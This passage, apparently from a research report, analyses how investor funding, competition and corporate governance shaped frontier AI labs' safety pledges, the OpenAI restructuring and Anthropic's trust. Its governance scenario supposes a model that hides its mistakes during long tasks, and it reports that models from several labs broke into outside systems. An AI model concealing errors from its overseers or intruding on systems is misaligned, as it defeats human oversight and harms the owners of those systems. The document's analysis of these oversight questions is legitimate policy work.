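| xAI | Procedures it "may utilize" | Framework based on California and EU rules |

Halting conditions used to be standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies from before Anthropic's rewrite, lists halting development as a shared element. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause pledges. One reviewer blamed Anthropic, saying its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board." But Anthropic's rewrite didn't start the trend, since Google had removed its hold five months earlier and OpenAI's clause was older still. Anthropic's own footnote about rivals, from October 2024, came before both.

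### Commitments that grew stricter

The rewrite that removed Anthropic's commitment to pause also added new duties. The company must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and hire an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures. It must also get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. These duties give outsiders more to criticize, but none requires Anthropic to pause.

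Google also tightened parts of its framework in April 2026. It added lower thresholds that trigger safeguards before a risk becomes severe, and raised its security standard to better protect against insiders and well-resourced criminals. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomed both changes but found that Google still relied on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

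Anthropic made its most concrete new promise in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for its rivals. The promise requires openness but doesn't limit how fast the company develops AI. The other two steps in Amodei's plan, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on those companies and governments agreeing.

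By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed legislation based on five principles:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI
- pacing

Amodei said Anthropic had taken voluntary "first steps" toward these principles, which it hoped to formalize over time. Until it does, it can reverse those steps as easily as it took them. The speed limits remain a proposal for lawmakers. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

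Embedded evaluators could still make a later promise to slow down more believable. Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing can collapse when firms hide new models from each other for too long, and evaluators who see unreleased models could reduce that secrecy. But evaluators would have to work inside several labs, and Anthropic can only admit them to its own.

### Financing dates and rival explanations

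The main changes are listed below with the financing that came closest to each.

| Change | Date | Financing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic loosens its testing rules | Oct 15, 2024 | No venture round that year |
| OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | Apr 15, 2025 | 15 days after a round of up to $40bn |
| Google's response plan no longer mentions a hold | Sept 22, 2025 | None |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause | Feb 24, 2026 | 12 days after a $30bn round |
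| Meta deletes "stop development" | Apr 8, 2026 | None |
| xAI adopts EU-based framework | June 30, 2026 | Same month as SpaceX's listing |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators | Sept 2026 | About two months before its listing |

The two most criticized changes, at OpenAI and Anthropic, both came within about two weeks after a very large funding round. The timing looks suspicious because a random date between January 2024 and March 2026 had roughly a one-in-twenty chance of falling that soon after one of the company's venture rounds. However, the two-week window was chosen after seeing the dates, and both companies were raising money or revising policies much of the time. Anthropic must also have started its comprehensive rewrite well before the round closed. Investors could have learned of the rewrite during negotiations, or asked for it, but the dates can't establish either. Anthropic's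 published reasons don't mention investors, which is only weak evidence against investor pressure because a company would have little reason to admit to it.

Competition has much better support than funding as a cause of these changes, because the companies wrote it into their policies. OpenAI's clause takes effect when a rival releases a dangerous system. Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on what its competitors have, and Google weighs the safeguards on other companies' models. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in its statement on dropping the pause. None of these clauses depends on the company's cash, its valuation or its investors' wishes. But funding can intensify competition, so it may be an indirect cause.

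The political explanation is harder to test. As Anthropic said, federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. This affected every American lab at once, which fits with several labs loosening their promises within a year or so. But California and the EU were adding requirements over the same period, and xAI's frameworks became more formal as a result.

New laws may have encouraged vaguer promises. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a firm pledge to stop creates a legal obligation as well as a moral one. This might help explain the wording Google and Meta chose in 2026. The explanation is less convincing for Anthropic and OpenAI, which put their legal commitments in separate documents.

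Competition seems the best single explanation for the lost pause commitments, with unworkable safeguards a secondary cause at Anthropic. Vague or unworkable early promises explain part of Anthropic's rewrite and perhaps some of Google's, but not why rivals' behavior became an excuse for less caution. A company that finds a safeguard impossible can say so and propose another without making its own caution depend on its rivals'.

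### Google and Meta as a comparison

Google and Meta fund their AI labs mostly from their own income, yet they didn't clearly loosen their safety policies less than Anthropic did. Google's hold disappeared before Anthropic's, and Meta deleted its promise to stop six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite. Both companies also tightened other parts of their frameworks, as Anthropic did. This counts against the simplest explanation, that labs weaken their policies mainly to please outside investors.

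It counts much less against an indirect effect. Google and Meta compete with labs that have raised hundreds of billions of dollars, so money that went to OpenAI could have led Google to weaken its promises. All the labs would then loosen their commitments together, which is roughly what happened. Google and Meta also have shareholders and very large data center bills, and Google owns part of Anthropic, so they are a poor substitute for a lab unaffected by investment.

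The companies also started from different positions. Anthropic began with the strictest promise, while Google had always allowed itself an alternative to a hold. Anthropic could therefore be said to have loosened the most, based on how much strength each company gave up, but its current policy could still be judged the better one because it specifies situations in which the company must delay training. Researchers would have to choose between these measures before they could treat either result as a test of how outside money affects safety commitments.

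### Independent scores

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the best-known grades of company safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies across 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. They graded against an absolute standard and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

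The table compares the five American labs' scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous winter.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety framework grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | D |

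Anthropic dropped its pause commitment between the two editions, yet its overall score fell by only 0.01. The experts sharply criticized the change, but it falls under one of six areas, and the company's new reports and reviews may have offset some of the loss. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for anyone who considers a pause the most important safeguard. Anthropic leads OpenAI by only 0.38 points, about one step on the grading scale. This gives limited support to the assumption behind Anthropic's rewrite, that a pause would let much less careful companies take the lead.

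No company scored above D+ in planning for the most extreme risks. Reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because they were not tied to release decisions, though xAI published its newer framework after the cutoff for evidence.

The scores have other weaknesses. The experts mostly saw what companies chose to publish, and the institute had to assume that official reports were truthful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta answered its survey but xAI did not, which may have lowered xAI's grade. The institute added two indicators and a new expert in 2026, so small changes between editions mean little. The institute also has its own position on AI development. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff," according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of its indicators is whether a company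 endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a more rigid method, rating twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Fixed weights make it easier to see which clause changed a score. But the method covers only the written framework, so a company could score well without following that framework.

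By mid-2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the most from outside investors, and they have the two highest scores on the institute's index. This is the opposite of what one would expect if investor pressure simply weakened safety. The pattern is weaker when xAI is included. OpenAI and Anthropic average 2.47, but adding xAI lowers the average for the three labs that depended on outside investors to 1.86, against 1.67 for Google and Meta. It is also unclear whether funding improves scores, since money may pay for safety teams, or investors may prefer companies that already look well run. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also began with a stated mission to develop AI safely, before most of the money arrived.

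Five companies are too few to support a statistical conclusion. If grades had nothing to do with funding, the two labs with the most outside money would take the top two places by chance one time in ten. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that chance is one in twenty or less, and they want the cases to be independent. These five labs are not independent, because they copy each other's policies and hire each other's staff, and Google owns part of a competitor.

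## Who can stop a release when money is at stake

A strict safety framework has little effect unless someone has the authority to enforce it when a release is worth a lot of money. Investment can change who has that authority, because investors may ask for votes, board seats or a new legal structure for the company. Employees who own shares also have a financial interest in releasing on time.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

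OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled both organizations and chose their own successors, so investors couldn't elect or remove them. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Microsoft had promised about $13 billion by 2023 but didn't have a seat on the board.

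On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employees who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

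Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could offer the staff salaries and computing power elsewhere. The directors could therefore have kept legal control of OpenAI and lost almost all its employees.

The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, cite a legal argument that employees with equity are "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a social mission. The events at OpenAI fit that argument but don't prove it, because the board had explained very little, many employees were loyal to Altman, and even employees without shares would have wanted to keep their jobs.

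Accounts also differ on whether the dismissal was about safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because of OpenAI's safety mission. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, attributed them to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If WilmerHale was right, the board wasn't trying to stop a dangerous release. The episode is still the best evidence of what can happen when directors with full legal power oppose both the staff and the largest investor.

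Fried and Reiter use "guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer to nobody else. Critics usually say that guardians give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much and harm both investors and their own cause. At OpenAI, the directors tried to remove Altman and lost their own seats. Fried and Reiter's other example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to end sales by its Israeli licensee. The parent company, Unilever, lost billions of dollars in market value, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

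Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the OpenAI directors might have done better if they had prepared the staff and explained themselves. However, the cases show that guardians need employees who will keep working for them and enough money to survive the dispute, as well as votes.

### Funding that depended on a new structure

OpenAI's next investors asked for a different structure. Investors in the $6.6 billion October 2024 round could demand their money back if OpenAI didn't convert to a for-profit company within two years. In the March 2025 round, SoftBank could reduce the total from $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. These are the clearest known cases of investors using money to change who controls a lab, because both the demand and the penalty were explicit.

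In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation and leaving the nonprofit as a separate charity. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit with charitable assets, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. They agreed only after setting 20 conditions, and OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline.

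The table summarizes a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan.

| | 2019–2025 | Proposal, Dec 2024 | Outcome, Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's power over the company | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt a release |
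| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The attorneys general can intervene if the committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. They also meet OpenAI's senior executives at least quarterly.

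These powers are formally strong, but the people who would use them are not very independent of the company. At the time of the restructuring, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was the computer scientist Zico Kolter, because he chaired the committee and the conditions bar its chair from sitting on both boards. Fried told Gioino that Altman had picked the current board and that its members were no more constrained than the directors of 2023. He also expected OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for changes if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

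Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's holding to 20%, about 83% would be enough. Each funding round that dilutes the Foundation slightly weakens its ability to block a removal, even if the new investors ask for nothing else.

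The Foundation will also receive more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its original stake was worth $130 billion, which implies a company value of $500 billion, so the target is around $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee toward speed. The effect on a single decision is probably small, since a two-month delay would barely matter over 15 years, but a long pause could matter more.

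Goldblatt, a legal scholar at UCLA, argues in a paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog that OpenAI's new structure "generates real friction but fires on the wrong triggers." In his view, Delaware designed public benefit corporations for businesses adding a public purpose, but OpenAI used the form to add a profit motive to a charity.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation before it had much money to protect. Its directors must weigh profit, its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. They can therefore give up profit for safety, but this duty doesn't oblige them to do so in any particular case. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*). Under Delaware law, only shareholders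 can sue over how directors balance these interests, and courts generally accept the decisions of informed, disinterested directors.

The company has five classes of common stock, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out.

| Class | Holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
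| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other three directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Large investments have therefore bought little formal control. Business partners such as Amazon and Google can invest billions and hold shares without votes. Public shareholders can vote, but the founders can outvote them all if a majority of founders agree. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. Business partners may still have informal influence because Anthropic needs their chips and data centers.

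The trust chooses four of the seven directors but fully controls only three of those seats. The founders control three others, so the remaining seat could decide a split vote. For that seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice and let employees decide by vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The same applies if the trust wants to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

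One of the trust's board seats was also empty shortly before the listing. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and an investor, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force in early October 2026. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided a three-to-three split over a release.

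The trustees choose their own successors. Past and present trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust could therefore depend heavily on Anthropic's own experts in a technical dispute, though experience in resisting political and financial pressure may be just as useful as technical expertise.

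### How the trust can end

Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's designers called this a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Critics objected that outsiders did not know how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could easily reach that threshold.

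According to NPR, dissolving the trust after the listing requires approval from all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Outside investors can't do it without the founders, so in this respect going public made the trust safer from investors but more dependent on the founders.

Roberto Tallarita, a professor at Harvard Law School, warned in comments to NPR that if trustees wanted to hold a model back for a couple of months, the founders and employees could still side against them and neutralize their control. Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

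The requirement that all seven founders agree is an important limit on this alliance, because one founder who sided with the trustees could save the trust. Dissolving it over a disputed model would also be very public. But the threat of dissolving it might be enough, since Fried expects guardians who can be removed to back down before a serious conflict. He considers this an advantage for investors, though it is a drawback if the guardians are right.

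Outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement in court only if, alone or as a group, they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year and keep them throughout the case, as Sharma noted. At Anthropic's listing price, that stake would be worth roughly $100 billion, slightly more than the whole public sale raised. A safety-minded pension fund would almost certainly have to rely on the trustees, the company or the founders' company, which have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

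### What employees stand to lose

When Anthropic listed, each of its seven founders had a stake worth more than $20 billion, and its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion. That averages $44 million per employee, or at most about $17 million if that total includes the founders' stakes, though holdings differed widely between early and recent hires. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the share price.

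An employee with the average holding of $44 million in shares would lose $440,000 on paper if a delayed release lowered the share price by 1%. Tallarita expects the share price to react when a safety decision hurts profits, and expects investors to press the company as a result. Employees would notice their own losses even if investors said nothing.

Holding equity can also encourage caution, because a serious accident would hurt the share price much more than a short delay. This incentive is strongest for accidents that people would quickly trace to the company. It is weaker for slow harms, or for a catastrophe so large that share prices no longer matter.

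Employees who are hard to replace have influence, and they can use it to press for caution as well as speed. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Four days later, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. The timing doesn't prove that the resignation caused the promise.

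Amodei addressed the concern about money on the day of the listing, saying, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." The pledge is more specific than Anthropic's general mission, but no legal mechanism enforces it, and Amodei belongs to the group that Tallarita thinks could override the trustees.

### Companies that answer to their founders

Anthropic's founder shares resemble those at Meta and Musk's companies, as Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The main difference is that Meta and SpaceX have no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX. Meta shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but Zuckerberg has used his votes to defeat these proposals.

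Other shareholders couldn't force Zuckerberg to release a model if he wanted to delay it for a year, or stop him from releasing one too early. They can sell their shares, which may matter to a founder whose own fortune is in the company or who needs to raise more money.

Founder control therefore protects a lab from investors but makes safety depend on one person's judgment, which can change. In July 2026, Musk proposed industry meetings on AI safety, and OpenAI's president endorsed the idea, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Shareholders could not have forced Musk to make that proposal and could not hold him to it.

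xAI did once have a formal public purpose. It started as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, the month in which it announced a $6 billion funding round. CNBC reported the change more than a year later. The timing doesn't show that investors asked for it, but it does show how little notice outsiders may get when a private company changes its legal duties.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

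Going public would have given OpenAI many new shareholders to answer to. Altman ruled out an IPO for 2026 because, he said, OpenAI had work to do on safety and on cooperation with governments, and he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company," as Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) reported in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*. He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, which he said lets the company make decisions that aren't obviously good for shareholders.

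The decision to delay OpenAI's listing came before the explanation given for it. In June, reports had already put the listing in 2027 and attributed the delay to Altman's wish for a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI's finance chief had separately told staff that the listing would happen in 2027 or sooner. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, listed valuation, readiness and safety as three explanations for the same date.

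Market conditions had given OpenAI good reasons to delay selling shares to the public. SpaceX's shares closed at $118.24 on July 23, about 12% below their offer price of $135, and Ma mentioned unsettled markets during the Iran war. OpenAI's private fundraising was also slow. The smaller round wasn't known until November, so it can't fully explain a decision made in September or earlier, but it suggests that a public sale at OpenAI's preferred price would have been difficult.

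Anthropic's record sale in November is evidence that the market was not simply closed to AI labs. Investors may have been more willing to buy Anthropic because its finances were stronger. Mowshowitz put its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion, while OpenAI had been making large operating losses. OpenAI's safety reason for delaying its listing may also have been sincere, since it had just dealt with the Hugging Face attack and would soon cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But the listing had already moved to 2027, so the safety concern is not known to have changed OpenAI's plans. Market conditions probably explain the original delay better, though safety may have made the delay easier to keep.

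### A disputed release at each company

Suppose that a week before a launch, a lab's safety team finds that the new model hides its mistakes during long tasks. The team wants 60 more days of testing. The company's safety framework doesn't clearly forbid the release, and customers are expecting the model.

| Company | Who decides first | Who can overrule them | Who else can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
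| OpenAI | Management | Safety and Security Committee; board | Attorneys general |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | The trust, by replacing directors |
| Google | Internal review body and management | Board, whose members the founders can outvote others to elect | Regulators, within their legal powers |
| Meta | Management under Zuckerberg | In practice, nobody while he controls the votes | Regulators, within their legal powers |
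| SpaceX (xAI) | Management under Musk | In practice, nobody while he controls the votes | Regulators, within their legal powers |

At OpenAI, the safety team would raise its objection with management, and the committee could then order the 60 days of testing. The committee wouldn't need to prove that the model had crossed a risk threshold. If the committee refused to act, the team could complain to an attorney general, who would have to show that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty. Showing this might take much longer than a week. Investors couldn't reverse the committee's order directly, but they could try to remove some of the company's directors, and employees could again threaten to leave.

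At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether the release plan is acceptable. The board and the trust must also approve the report, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems already pose similar risks. If the two executives argue instead that the model is safe enough on its own, the trust has no direct vote.

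Narasimhan and Liddell, who make up the board's safety and risk committee, could take the team's objection to the full board. With all seven seats filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three, but only if all four agreed. If they refused to act, the trustees could replace them, subject to the special rules for the shared seat. The founders could respond by trying to dissolve the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. To stop an ordinary release, however, the trust would mostly have to work through the board.

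Google's governance is closer to Meta's than to Anthropic's. Its internal review body can withhold approval under the company's framework, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half of the votes at Alphabet. No outside trustee or foundation at Google can take the safety team's side. At Meta and xAI, the safety team would have to persuade the founder or someone he listens to.

OpenAI's structure is better suited to stopping a single dangerous release, because its committee has explicit power to do so. Anthropic's trust has broader power over who runs the company, but using it would be slower. Neither structure helps much if the safety team's objection never reaches the people who could act on it.

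### Powers that people have used

The attorneys general have used their power most effectively. OpenAI published a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, then adopted a different one after they objected to parts of it. That meets the test for a real constraint, although it changed the company's structure rather than a release. California also sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, but it was responding to an incident rather than preventing a launch.

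OpenAI's directors dismissed the company's chief executive, but employees and Microsoft helped reverse the decision. Investors who came later set deadlines for a new corporate structure. OpenAI met the deadlines, on terms that left the nonprofit with more power than the company had proposed.

It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee has ever halted a release. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for delays until OpenAI had dealt with certain risks, but he declined to say whether it had done so. OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the public explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, so the committee's part in that decision is unclear.

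Anthropic's trust has elected directors and chosen new trustees, including Bernanke. It is not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a model, and nobody has tried to dissolve it. Fried considers the arrangement untested and suggests that 10 or 15 years of success might persuade other companies to copy it.

Anthropic's management supported the restriction on Mythos, so the trust did not need to overrule anyone. A release is harder to stop when executives want it and the people meant to restrain them disagree. The closest known example is the OpenAI employees' warning about poor monitoring, which they sent to the same executives who were trying to keep the release on schedule.

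## The case that commercial success strengthens safety

People who defend investment in careful labs argue that it makes AI safer for four reasons, any of which could be true without the others. The money pays for safety research on the strongest models. Rivals copy a successful lab's practices. A rich lab can refuse business it considers dangerous. And customers, investors and insurers demand safety because they share the losses from accidents.

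### Paying for safety research

Some safety problems appear only in the most capable models. Researchers need access to those models to study these problems, and someone has to pay for the training. The researchers don't have to work for the company that pays, as METR's work inside Anthropic showed, but outsiders see only what the lab allows. Having safety researchers on staff at a leading lab is therefore an advantage.

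It is less clear how much of the money reaches safety research. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Anthropic said its new funding would support research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), along with more computing and larger product lines. That list does not include how much each would receive.

Anthropic has since estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12%, though the two categories may overlap. The estimate covers a single week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. The company proposed such measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*,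 and said it would expect the numbers to change if labs agreed to slow down together.

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, as in July, safety received about $580 million, or roughly 4.8% of Anthropic's total spending on computing. Gan assumed nearly the same share, 5%, for labs racing at full speed. At 6%, another $1 billion of research computing would add $60 million for safety and up to $940 million for making models more capable. More capital does fund more safety research, but it may add more risk than that research removes.

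Commercial success can also pay for public benefits that have little to do with safety research. In October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board can add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the listing valuation, the 5% would be worth about $75 billion, some 65 times the estimated annual spending on safety compute. But Anthropic's examples of what the fund could support are donations to nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic keeps safety research inside the company because that research also has commercial value.

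### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

A lab can have plenty of capital and still give its safety researchers too few resources. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing capacity it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

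OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft throughout this period, so a general lack of money is a poor explanation. But chips were scarce, and the team had to compete for them with products that customers were already using. A fast-growing lab may have more computing power in total and still have none to spare.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was based on the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023. If that capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. A promised share of current capacity, reported every quarter, would be harder to reduce without anyone noticing.

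### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful lab can also make its rivals more careful, an effect he calls a "race to the top." In his November essay, he describes several ways this could happen. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques the lab publishes. The lab's risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. And responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt similar practices.

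His most detailed example is recruiting. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When a candidate accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

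This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and in it he doesn't say what X was. The mechanism is plausible, but it should work much better for cheap practices than for expensive ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival loses 20 researchers a year because it lacks X, and that each is worth $5 million more to it than the next-best candidate. Copying X is then worth $100 million a year. That would pay for a good team of evaluators, but not for a one-month delay that cost OpenAI a tenth of its revenue, or about $330 million.

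Trout argues that labs spend too little on safety research partly because their rivals can use the results without paying. Amodei's race to the top depends on rivals using published research in this way. A technique that is easier to copy helps that race more, but any one lab has less commercial reason to develop it.

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. Anthropic's example probably helped, but political pressure is another likely cause, because sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that they would publish frameworks.

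Anthropic's commercial success is a less likely reason that rivals copied it, because the company was still small when they began. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. This fits the history of the frameworks, but it weakens the argument that a lab must win commercially to have influence.

If a leading company has more influence over its rivals, it can weaken their safety commitments as well as strengthen them. By 2026, Anthropic was one of the two most valuable labs, and its retreat from its pause commitment may have made it easier for other labs to defend their own retreats.

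Embedded evaluators are a newer test of Amodei's argument. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably after Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, and the White House Accord recommended similar steps. Anthropic was a commercial leader by then, so the timing fits his argument better. However, models from several labs had just broken into outside systems, which gave those labs their own reasons to welcome outside checks.

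### The cost of being ahead

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy. He writes that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much good influence a new lab would need. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs and 75% with three, but it falls to 6% if the third lab gets everyone to follow a common rule on speed. Assuming two labs alone would never have agreed to such a rule, the third lab lowers the chance of catastrophe only if it has at least a 32% chance of bringing the rule about.

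That estimate has all the weaknesses of Gan's calibration. It also assumes the third lab is no more careful than the others and leaves out any smaller improvements that lab might inspire. But it shows why evidence that rivals copied a practice isn't enough, since the copied practices have to reduce risk by more than the extra competition increases it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about what the right choices by companies and the American government could achieve. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they expect such a slowdown to require an international agreement. If they are right, a race to the top among American labs could help but would not be nearly enough to make the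 risk that small.

### Should the leader set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, objects to Amodei being the one to propose the slowdown. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for pacing. The company was also preparing to list its shares, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

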